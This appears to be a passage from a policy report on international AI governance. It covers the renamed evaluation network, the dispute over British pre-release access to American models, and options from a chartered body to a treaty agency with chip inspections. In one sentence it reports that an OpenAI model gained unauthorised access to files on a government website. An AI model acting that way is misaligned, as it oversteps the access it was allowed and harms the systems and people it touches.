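In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The release uses "safety" only in the old name. The minister quoted in it spoke of trust, and the British institute's interim director spoke of rigorous and practical testing.

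Britain became Network Coordinator at the same meeting. The mission statement did not include this role, and the release gives the coordinator no authority over other members. British officials help shape the programme and draft the common documents. The British institute has described this as its role "in 2026", so another member could presumably take over later.

The American and British governments describe the Network's purpose differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI founded the Network and takes part in it to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also says that CAISI will keep advocating for American interests there. Two months earlier, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, had spoken of bringing nations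 together and unlocking AI's benefits for everyone.

The two governments can work together despite this difference because they mostly discuss measurement methods. The difference would become hard to ignore if China asked to join. A Chinese institute might have plenty to contribute on the statistics of testing, but CAISI probably couldn't welcome it into a group that the Americans see partly as a way to counter authoritarian influence.

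### What the members agreed in 2026

The first product of the renamed Network was a short statement in February 2026, UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed on eight points:

- Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they design a test.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
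- They should choose settings that suit the purpose, since testing a model at its best differs from testing it in ordinary use.
- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should state the main findings in language that policymakers can follow.
- They should make results valid beyond the test, and include estimates of uncertainty.
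- They should take account of different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would argue with any of these, but the members had left harder questions open. They had not settled whether a test should start from a theory of how a capability could cause real harm, what to test first when money is short, or how flexible a standard report should be. They did not know how best to test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it. They also had not agreed what information evaluators should share and what they should keep secret because it might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. An international body would need to settle this last question before its members could pool their most important results.

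The members met again in Seoul in July, alongside another research conference. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three papers that took up some of these questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible while withholding sensitive details, such as data on chemical and biological weapons. France's advised evaluators to begin with tests that need few resources and to ask what decision a result could change. A single institute wrote each paper, so none is a common position.

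The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also published its first full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July, as British ministers had promised in April. The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and have software, often another language model, mark the answers. It takes them through defining a purpose, choosing benchmarks, running the test and finding errors. It recommends, for example, checking whether a model may have seen the questions during training and comparing a sample of the automated marks with human judgements.

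The network's advice on comparing models is its most useful for international cooperation. Its members say evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders. But evaluators can vary the prompts and settings if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's abilities. If institutes followed this advice, they could at least tell whether their results differed because of the models or because of the scoring.

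The guide supplies some of the test procedures that Brookings thought institutes would have to agree on, but no thresholds. The members also left out how to interpret results, although shared interpretation was one of their four original priorities. The guide does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people do something dangerous, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, or the special problems of testing agents. Agents worried governments most in 2026. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. The members plan to give agents particular attention in their next round of guidance.

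The Network still coordinates, but now mainly by agreeing how to test. Ten governments with different interests produced the July guide on time, and within five months the British coordinator turned a list of general principles into something a new evaluator could use, although the guide relies heavily on NIST's own guidance. The members no longer seem to do much testing together. The most powerful member has done little in the joint tests since the pilot, and the papers of January 2026 describe tests from the year before. The members have also never promised to act on what a test finds.

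### Access to models and the British dispute

The institutes could run the pilot and the second exercise's language tests without anyone's permission because the models were open-weight. They cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer provides it. The British institute does this work through voluntary arrangements, and had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). CAISI has its own agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May. An agreement with one institute does not oblige a company to work with the other nine.

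The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in September 2026. On 1 September, the American developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved American organisations, but not to the British institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access, but that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

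Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, and a senior American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The White House wanted to secure American systems before its partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

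As described, this was a demand to go first, though some later reports called it a ban. The delay can harm a safety institute nearly as much as a ban would, since a developer may release the model before the British have had their turn. It is unclear how far the request explains the missing Mythos model. Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access, and de Zoete's account of Astra shows that the British had not lost all access.

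Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the same American office had asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The office's director was also among those who told CAISI to stop publishing. CAISI represents the United States in the Network, but it evidently does not decide whether the Network's other members can see an American model.

On 12 October, Narayan announced in a speech at Imperial College London that the British institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That morning's Telegraph had reported that the White House had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied for the change. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, also described a reversal. Narayan credited talks with the American government and the companies,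 including a gathering that King Charles hosted in Scotland.

The Reuters report, published in The Indian Express as *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, was more cautious, noting that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access and that Narayan had not named all the models under test. The one he named came from Google, which was not among the companies in the original request. His announcement therefore does not show that OpenAI and Anthropic are once again free to share a new model before the Americans have finished with it. Neither government has published terms. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), British ministers refuse to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute tests, so outsiders will struggle to check.

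Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The British institute is the Network's coordinator and its best-funded tester, yet it still needed help from ministers and a king, and several weeks of lobbying, to recover its place. Kenya or Canada would have far less to bargain with.

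The Network's founding statement would not help resolve such a dispute, because members promised to share results from their own evaluations only "as appropriate" and said nothing about sharing access. Britain has looked for other partners. *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), a Reuters report published by ARY News in April, reports that Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said Britain would work with France, Germany, Canada and others on AI security. These partners could learn a good deal from the British testers, but they would still need permission from American companies, and probably the American government, to see most of the models.

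## Formal recognition of the network

The Network is the easiest starting point for an international body because it already has ten members, a coordinator and a programme of work. Governments could give it an agreed status in four steps, each more demanding than the last.

| Step | Who must consent | What changes | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summit declaration names the Network as the signatories' technical body | The governments that endorse the text, and the Network's members | The Network gets a task from governments outside it, but no staff, money or powers | It stops taking part |
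| A charter sets entry criteria and creates a chair and a paid secretariat | The ten members, the ministries above them and whoever approves their budgets | Outsiders learn how to join, and permanent staff run the work between meetings | By giving notice, if the charter provides for it |
| An existing organisation such as the OECD hosts the Network | The Network's members and the host's own member states | The host employs the staff, holds the money and signs contracts | By ending its part in the hosting agreement or not renewing it |
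| Members recognise one another's test results | The institutes' directors, with their governments' approval, and legislators or regulators if a result is to have legal effect | An institute can rely on a foreign test instead of repeating it | By giving notice, and changing any national rule that relies on foreign tests |

Governments could stop after any step. They could also recognise test results before finding a host for the Network, because institutes can trust each other's work without a common host.

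### A declaration naming the Network

The Geneva summit in June 2027 is the obvious occasion for a declaration. One paragraph would be enough if it named the Network as the signatories' technical body on frontier AI and asked it for something specific, such as an annual statement of which test methods its members trust. Even that would be progress, because the New Delhi endorsers did not mention the Network. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls the Network one of the most tangible innovations of the summit series. She wants governments to strengthen it and link its work to the UN's scientific panel.

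In July 2026 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published a broader argument for building on the institutes. It argued that governments have produced plenty of principles but few institutions that can put them into practice. It wanted the institutes to become shared public infrastructure, exchanging test methods and benchmarks, describing AI incidents in common categories, and tracking which countries can do which tasks. The model was the internet, which depends on common standards and has no central authority.

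The comparison with the internet is slightly too favourable to the Network, because an institute can ignore the Network's guide to testing without losing anything, while a computer network that ignores the internet's protocols loses its connection at once. The institutes would therefore need some other reason to keep using common methods, and a declaration does not give them one. The next summit's host could also leave the paragraph on the Network out of its declaration.

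China and the other signatories outside the Network would also be endorsing a technical body in which they have no seat. They would probably ask how to get one, which only a charter could specify.

### A charter and a paid secretariat

Shortly before the Network first met, the Washington think tank CSIS drew up nine questions for the members that make a useful agenda for a charter (*The AI Safety Institute International Network*, 2024). Three are about goals: what to work on first, what to produce and by when. Four are about operations: how members would collaborate, whether they would specialise, whether the summits would remain their main venue, and how leadership and voting would work. The last two are about how the Network would fit in with bodies such as the OECD and the UN, and whether any country could join.

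The members have since dealt with most of the questions about goals. They concentrated on evaluation methods, as CSIS had advised, and published their guide. They have not settled who leads the Network or who can join. CSIS observed that the Network by default made decisions by consensus or let members opt in, and suggested that influence should eventually depend on how much time, money and expertise each member contributes. It expected this to put the United States and Britain in charge. It also suggested that applicants should have to show a minimum level of expertise, and that other countries could take part through partnerships with the OECD or the G20.

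A rule that gave members influence based on their contributions would currently give Singapore more say than the United States, judging by the joint tests, and the American government would be unlikely to sign such a charter. Consensus and a rotating chair would be less fair to the members that do most of the work, but much easier to agree on.

A secretariat would help with a weakness that the Centre for Future Generations identified in 2024, when it named elections and funding as the outside factors most likely to determine the institutes' future. Rishi Sunak's support, for example, had allowed the British institute to move quickly. The think tank predicted that Britain would keep leading the Network despite political changes, and that the American institute might play a smaller part if it lacked stable funding and political backing. These predictions have held up well, at least for the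 joint tests. The think tank left the design of the Network itself for later work.

A secretariat funded by several governments could keep the records and organise the next exercise even if one of them lost interest, but it could not replace the testers if a large institute withdrew them.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is the best precedent for a chartered body without a treaty. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries created it at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Bankhaus Herstatt and other disturbances in the markets. It first met in February 1975. Under its *Charter*, the committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. Members decide by consensus. Central bank governors and heads of supervision appoint the chair for a three-year term, renewable once. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) provides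 the secretariat, and most of the professional staff are on loan from members.

In 1988 the Basel Committee called for banks to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Virtually every country with internationally active banks introduced the rule, including many that had no seat on the Committee. Since 2012 the members have also reviewed whether each has put the agreed standards into its own law. The Committee's *Organisation and governance* page lists 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States and China. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, a scholarly chapter, notes that the Committee has no legal personality.

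So an informal body can include both powers and change what companies do around the world. But Basel's members are central banks and supervisors, which already have authority over banks at home and can turn a common standard into a domestic requirement. Among the Network's members, only the EU's AI Office has comparable authority. Adopting Basel's charter would therefore not give the Network the domestic authority that makes Basel's standards effective.

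The Basel Committee was also slow. It proposed its second capital framework in June 1999 and released it in June 2004, long enough for several generations of AI models. Self-assessment also caused problems. From 1996 the Committee allowed banks to use their own models to calculate part of the capital they needed. It later found a worrying degree of variation in how banks calculated their risks, and in 2017 it limited how far these models could reduce a bank's capital requirement. An AI institute that relied on developers' own safety tests would have the same problem.

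The Basel charter has no clause on leaving. The Network's charter should have one that requires notice, so that the remaining members have time to replace a departing government's money and staff.

### Hosting by the OECD

A secretariat needs an organisation to employ its staff. The British institute coordinates the Network now, but this makes the Network dependent on the British government. The OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy economies, could take over, as it did with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI).

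GPAI began in 2019 as a French and Canadian project, which *Two global AI initiatives merge* (Science Business, 2024) describes as hyper-ambitious. It was a separate partnership, but the OECD housed its secretariat under a memorandum with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members negotiated a replacement during 2023 (GPAI, 2024). A plan for an integrated partnership with the OECD followed. It went to GPAI's executive council for a meeting on 26 June 2024, after which ministers were to approve it in writing. At a meeting in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July, they announced that GPAI and the OECD's own AI work would combine under the GPAI name.

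The combined partnership started with 44 countries and was open to new members, provided they were committed to the OECD's Recommendation on AI (OECD, 2024). The OECD also says that all the countries take part on an equal footing and that a new member needs the consent of the full membership. Singapore belongs to the partnership without being an OECD member. The Network could presumably be hosted on similar terms without losing Singapore or Kenya, its two members outside the OECD.

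The Network would gain an organisation that could employ its staff, hold a common fund and sign agreements with developers. No government would have to ratify anything. Leaving could also be simple. GPAI's hosting memorandum had an end date, so a party that wanted to leave could have declined to renew it.

However, GPAI does not test unreleased models. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* page describes a GPAI council that includes business and civil society as well as ministers. Such a council suits policy discussion, but few developers would send it confidential information about a dangerous capability. CSIS warned that the institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information even with one another. It makes sense for the host to run the secretariat and for the national institutes to keep the models and the most dangerous findings.

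Hosting also has political drawbacks. GPAI gained a stable host but gave up much of its separate identity. A host may also decide who can attend. Russia's central bank is still on the Basel Committee's list of members, but it has lost access to all BIS meetings and services. China is not an OECD member and would have good reason to ask who would control attendance.

### Recognition of test results

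If Japan's institute tests a model today, Canada's can read the published result but has not promised to rely on it. Under mutual recognition, each institute would promise to rely on the other's results. National measurement institutes, the laboratories that keep each country's standards for length, mass, time and other quantities, made a similar promise in October 1999.

*Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) sets out the terms of the arrangement. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which works under an existing treaty, the Metre Convention, drew it up for the institutes' directors to sign with their governments' approval. It states that it is "not a diplomatic treaty" and creates no binding rights or obligations in national or international law. A director can withdraw by giving six months' notice.

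To earn recognition, an institute must take part in "key comparisons", in which laboratories make the same measurement by a specified procedure and the organisers calculate a reference value. The institute's degree of equivalence is its deviation from that value, together with the uncertainty of the deviation. It must also run a quality system, and experts from other institutes may visit to check its work. A joint committee reviews the capabilities the institute claims, and those it accepts go into a public database. The other participants recognise the institute's certificates only for the quantities and ranges listed there.

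That last feature would suit AI testing well. The Network could recognise Singapore's tests of multilingual safeguards and Britain's tests of cyber capabilities without treating either institute as reliable for every type of test. A member could also begin with one type and add others later.

The measurement arrangement, which the international bureau BIPM coordinates, has grown a lot. BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021) records that institutes from 38 member states and two international organisations originally signed it. BIPM's *CIPM MRA participants* now lists 258 institutes. Much of the demand came from trade. In its resolution on the arrangement, CGPM (1999), the conference of the Metre Convention's member states, cited the growing need to show that measurements and test results were equivalent across borders.

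AI institutes would start with much less than the measurement institutes, which already had a treaty, a permanent bureau and about a decade of comparisons. The Network has run three exercises and has no treaty. A developer can also update a model halfway through a comparison, whereas a standard kilogram stays much the same from one laboratory to the next. All the laboratories also need access to the same model. The Network could use open-weight models for its key comparisons, since no company can withdraw a copy that the institutes already have. This would show whether the institutes' methods agree, but it would not settle whether an American company will let Kenya test its next model.

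The measurement arrangement also covers only the institutes that sign it, not the regulators in their countries. For a Singaporean test to count as evidence under the AI Act, the EU would have to accept it under its own rules, and a promise between two institutes would not be enough. A more gradual way to prepare for this is to turn common methods into international technical standards, which regulators can then refer to. Partly for this reason, the Atlantic Council (2024) advised the institutes to take their testing work to the international standards bodies.

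### When two results agree

Before accepting a foreign test, a government needs to know how closely two institutes' results should match. In a hypothetical example, two institutes test the same model, each on 200 tasks drawn independently at random from the same large pool. The model passes 62 per cent at one institute and 54 per cent at the other. A minister might well conclude that one institute has made a mistake.

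The difference is eight percentage points, but some of it will come from the luck of the draw. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if the institutes repeated the exercise with fresh tasks:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

The results are about 1.6 standard errors apart (8 / 4.9). Statisticians usually want about two before they call a difference clear. Two institutes with identical methods would see a gap at least this large roughly one time in ten.

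Now suppose that each institute had used 800 tasks and found the same percentages. Four times as many tasks halve the standard error.

| Tasks at each institute | Standard error of the difference | Gap in standard errors | 95% range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.9 points | 1.6 | −2 to 18 points |
| 800 | 2.5 points | 3.3 | 3 to 13 points |

Luck is a poor explanation for a difference of 3.3 standard errors. The institutes almost certainly differ in some other way, such as their settings, their translations or the software that marks the answers.

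The true gap between the 200-task results could be anywhere from zero to 18 points, so the lack of a clear disagreement does not show that they agree. If governments accepted every foreign result that did not clearly conflict with their own, they would reward small tests, because a test of only 20 tasks would rarely produce a clear conflict. They should decide in advance how large a gap they can tolerate, and accept a test only when the whole range of possible gaps falls within that limit. With a tolerance of ten points, neither row of the table would qualify. The measurement institutes state each deviation with its uncertainty, which is the information this rule requires.

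Legal thresholds make the problem worse. If a law required a pass rate of 60 per cent, the model would be legal in one country and illegal in the other, even though chance could explain the difference between the two results. A regulator could avoid this by asking for a larger test whenever a result falls near the threshold.

Adding tasks to a test does not correct errors that the small and large versions share. In the Network's third exercise, the judge models' judgments often differed from those of human reviewers, and a judge model that is inaccurate on 20 tasks will be just as inaccurate on 800. Recognition should therefore start with narrow tests for which institutes have already compared their judge models. A government should probably still repeat any foreign test before basing a ban on it.

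### Objections to recognition

Formal recognition might keep the network small, because its ten members would write the entry criteria and requiring technical capacity would exclude most of the world. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found that only 26.8 per cent of the African states they measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. They argue that Africans have had little influence over the rules so far. The Atlantic Council also warned that testing methods from a handful of countries may miss how AI behaves elsewhere.

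Supporters of a charter can reply that the Network is already a small club, and that with written criteria outsiders would at least know what they need to do to join. Basel's record only partly supports this. The Committee did expand, but the two enlargements it lists came in 2009 and 2014, more than thirty years after its first meeting. It has been quicker to consult outsiders, and its consultative group includes Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda. The measurement arrangement is a better model, because institutes from associate countries can join through a regional organisation. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI safety institute, and a charter could give such an institute a seat on behalf of countries that cannot afford their own.

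The political objection is harder to answer. The Network has survived partly because it is obscure. Officials can discuss scoring methods without a president's approval, but a charter would require each government to say whether it wants the Network at all. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the American government, after renaming its own institute, also dropped "safety" from the name of the institute's consortium of about 280 organisations and emphasised innovation.

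The usual reply is that politics affects the institutes even without a charter, as the White House's orders to CAISI showed, and that a charter would at least make a member's departure public and slow. It is also somewhat reassuring that the consortium's new task groups still cover testing, risks, and chemical and biological security. Asking for a charter could still lead a sceptical government to leave when it would otherwise have stayed and done little. To lower that risk, directors could sign a technical document that ministers only approve, as the 1999 arrangement suggests. The members could also agree on the scientific parts first and leave the name, the chair and the budget until later.

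Critics are also right that recognition adds no power over companies. None of the four steps would oblige a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. But recognition would give companies a reason to cooperate. CSIS, in a paper Microsoft helped to fund, argued that proving a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions would be inefficient and often too expensive. A developer might open its model to one trusted institute if nine other governments would then accept the result. It would have little reason to do so, however, while most of those governments require no test.

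Recognition could also strengthen a member that already has legal powers. CSIS expected that the EU's AI Office might draw on the Network's work when writing its codes of practice for developers of advanced models. A common test could then gain legal force in Europe while remaining voluntary elsewhere, much as Basel's standards do when national supervisors adopt them. But this arrangement would not settle a dispute like the one over British access in September 2026. To do that, the charter would need a promise that members will not block one another's access, and the United States would have to agree to it.

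## A new agency founded by treaty

A treaty could require its parties, under international law, to give each other access to AI models. This could address disputes like the one over the White House's request that American developers keep their newest models from the British institute. Even a formally recognised Network could not have overruled that request. A treaty could also give an agency legal personality, inspectors and a budget funded by compulsory contributions from members. But the negotiations would probably take years, and any state could stay out.

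### From a mandate to a working agency

The process starts with a mandate to negotiate, in which governments settle who takes part, what the talks cover and whether the result will be binding. This step alone can take years. The UN secretary-general wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. But Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* relays a Washington Post report that, in early September 2026, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours in closed session in Geneva and deleted a requirement that such weapons operate predictably and reliably. The countries were due to return in November to discuss whether the talks should have a formal mandate.

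Once negotiators have a mandate, they write the text and governments sign it. Signing usually shows only that a government intends to join. To be bound, a state must ratify the treaty, which means completing its own legal procedure and then formally notifying the others. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

The treaty enters into force once it has the ratifications its text requires. The members then approve a budget, appoint a head and hire staff. A preparatory commission usually does the groundwork while ratifications come in, so the agency can open soon after the treaty takes effect.

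The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) were both founded by treaty, but at very different speeds.

| Stage | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | President Eisenhower proposes an agency in December 1953, and the UN General Assembly backs negotiations a year later | A working group on a chemical weapons ban starts in Geneva in 1980 |
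| Text | A conference of 81 countries approves the statute in October 1956 | Negotiators complete the convention in September 1992 |
| Opening for signature | 26 October 1956 | 13 January 1993 |
| Ratifications needed | 18, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States | 65, followed by a wait of 180 days |
| Entry into force | 29 July 1957 | 29 April 1997 |
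| First conference of members | October 1957 | May 1997 |

The IAEA came into being less than four years after Eisenhower's speech, and the OPCW 17 years after its first working group. If the Geneva summit produced a mandate in June 2027, an AI agency could exist by early 2031 at the faster pace and in 2044 at the slower one. AI would change a great deal in either period. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in four years, the time between the chemical weapons treaty's signature and its entry into force.

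The IAEA's speed is also a little misleading, because its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it had no model agreement for wider inspections until the early 1970s. The chemical weapons negotiators settled far more in advance, and their convention runs to 167 pages. The Biological Weapons Convention of the 1970s has fewer than four pages and created no organisation to implement it.

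The treaty's conditions for entry into force may matter as much as any of its inspection provisions. The IAEA's statute required ratification by at least three of the five leading nuclear countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not require any particular country to ratify, and the United States did so only four days before it took effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China. Neither has ratified it, so it has never entered into force. An AI treaty that required both countries to ratify would let either one prevent the agency from opening, while a treaty that required neither might create an agency without access to most of the models it was meant to oversee.

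### Four models from Ho and colleagues

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which Lewis Ho wrote with ten colleagues in 2023, is the fullest early survey of possible agencies. It describes four models. Governments could combine them or give the work to existing organisations.

A Commission on Frontier AI would establish a common scientific view of AI's opportunities and risks. The International AI Safety Report already does much of this without a treaty. The paper recommended a buffer between the commission's experts and policymakers, but questioned whether a commission with broad political representation could reach a scientific consensus.

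An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers and engineers together and give them computing power and advanced models to study. Its precedents are CERN and ITER, the international fusion project. The proposal warns that the project might not get enough access to models, and that it could take safety researchers away from the companies that build them.

A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly, much as Gavi does with vaccines. It could offer its technology as a reward to countries that accept strict rules. It could also use its systems defensively, for example to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. But a model capable of such work might be very dangerous if someone stole it.

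An Advanced AI Governance Organization is the model that would benefit most from a treaty. It would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The paper describes three levels of monitoring. At the mildest level, countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. At the next, the organisation reviews each country's rules and sometimes their enforcement, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety. The most intrusive level would involve detecting and inspecting large data centres. It will be harder to get governments to consent to monitoring that requires them to reveal more.

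The paper acknowledged weaknesses in this design. International standards take a long time to write, and a frontier model may be outdated and widely available within a year. States also need a reason to join, so the paper suggested offering members technical help and access to AI or computing power, and restricting imports from countries outside the scheme.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization, with trade restrictions as a central part of the plan. The organisation would certify jurisdictions, not companies or individual models. Each government would regulate the developers on its territory, and the organisation would judge whether that oversight met the international standard.

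Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and stop exporting specialised hardware to those jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues suggest making both restrictions a condition of certification, which would help the scheme spread. For example, a certified country that keeps importing cars with driving software from an uncertified one may lose its own certificate and its access to other members' markets.

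A country can close its airspace to flights from places that fall short of ICAO's standards. That precedent is encouraging, but a similar ban on AI would be harder to enforce because the origin of AI is often not visible. A manufacturer may have used a foreign model to write a few hundred lines of code or to design one component, and a customs officer could not tell from the finished product. The ban would be easier to apply to AI services that a foreign company sells directly.

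The big political advantage of certifying countries rather than inspecting companies is that no foreign official needs to handle an American or Chinese model. But the organisation would depend on governments to police their own most valuable companies, so it would need to examine how a government enforced its rules as well as the rules themselves.

### Belfield's path from the Network

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed four institutions that would reinforce one another. The first is national regulation of very large training runs. Regulators would start with runs that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations and raise the threshold over time. Developers would have to notify the government before training, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and, eventually, obtain permission to release it.

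The second institution, an International AI Agency, would write common standards for these national systems and check compliance. Unlike the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose, it would monitor companies and data centres as well as governments. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, following the example of the IAEA, which has a mandate both to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to prevent its misuse.

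Belfield's third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to comply. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), parties restrict exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards. Similarly, a country could buy the most advanced AI chips in large numbers only if the agency had found it compliant. Stockpiling would not help for long, since new generations of chips quickly make the old ones uncompetitive.

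The fourth institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would jointly train frontier models. It would build AI more than oversee it, though Belfield thought fewer and better-protected facilities would be easier to secure.

He expected the agency to grow out of the Network in five phases. Two years later, there has been some progress on the first two phases and very little on the rest.

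| Phase | What Belfield proposed | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National institutes test the 2025 generation of models | The British institute tests many models, but most members have far less access |
| 2 | The Network develops joint testing and ways to share information | Members have run three joint tests and published a guide, but may still withhold results |
| 3 | The summits agree on risk thresholds and common safeguards | The Paris and New Delhi declarations set none |
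| 4 | Monitors compare companies' conduct with their promises and try out remote checks | Governments have appointed nobody to check the Seoul commitments |
| 5 | Inspectors try out audits of the largest data centres | The Network has no mandate to do this |

The plan stalled at the first step that required political agreement. Scientists could improve the tests without settling what level of risk was acceptable, but an inspector would have no standard to enforce until that was settled. Belfield said the whole process might take decades, so two slow years do not refute him, but they suggest that technical cooperation will not turn into an agency on its own.

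He also thought that the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, because of the general antagonism between the United States and China, Chinese objections to American export controls on chips, and Western fears of espionage. China could in principle gain access to chips by accepting the agency's safeguards, an option it lacks under the existing controls. But it would need permission from its rivals to buy chips, which it wants to make itself.

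### What inspectors would check

An inspectorate would have three main things to look at: the chips, the training runs and the finished models.

Belfield suggests a registry that gives each advanced chip its own identity number and records every transfer. He thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start it. Inspectors would then visit suppliers and data centres at random to check that the records were accurate and that no one had tampered with the chips.

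They would not have to check every chip. Suppose that a company declares 100,000 chips and has secretly altered 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent. If inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95 per cent

If only 100 chips were altered, the same sample would detect the fraud about a quarter of the time, and inspectors would need to check roughly 3,000 chips to restore the 95 per cent chance of detection. Inspectors would still have the advantage, because a frontier training run takes thousands of chips and a small fraud would achieve little. However, sampling cannot find undeclared data centres.

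An inspector could check for smuggled chips by sending a chip a coded challenge and timing the answer. A signal takes about a millisecond to cover 200 kilometres of optical fibre. Because the signal has to travel there and back, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away by cable. The owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer.

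Training runs are harder to check without exposing trade secrets. One method Belfield describes also sends coded challenges to random chips. If a chip does not reply in time, it may be busy with a training run that the company has not reported. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Inspectors could also check the company's declarations against anonymised usage reports or by visiting a few randomly chosen racks.

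Developers will still object. In the 1990s, American pharmaceutical companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, and governments never agreed on a verification protocol.

Model evaluations require the closest access, sometimes including the weights. Belfield wants models tested during training as well as after it, so that evaluators can spot a dangerous capability before the model is finished.

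Some of these checks are closer to ready than others. In 2024, Belfield still described the registry and the hardware features as future steps, and he wanted considerable research and pilot projects before anyone relied on inspections. Evaluation is further along because national institutes already do it, but the software judges proved unreliable in the Network's test of agents, and the Network's guide sets no risk thresholds. Today, an inspector could report how a model did on a particular test but could not responsibly certify the model as safe.

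All these checks also rely on dangerous models needing enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield acknowledges that his plan would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working, algorithms became far more efficient, or developers could spread training across many small sites. Any fixed threshold already faces a difficulty because the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance is falling. The agency could lower the threshold to cover models trained with less computing power, but it would then have many more developers to inspect.

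### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Much of the debate about a treaty agency concerns how closely AI resembles nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear domain. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, its future course is uncertain, people disagree about how dangerous it is, and private companies do much of the research.

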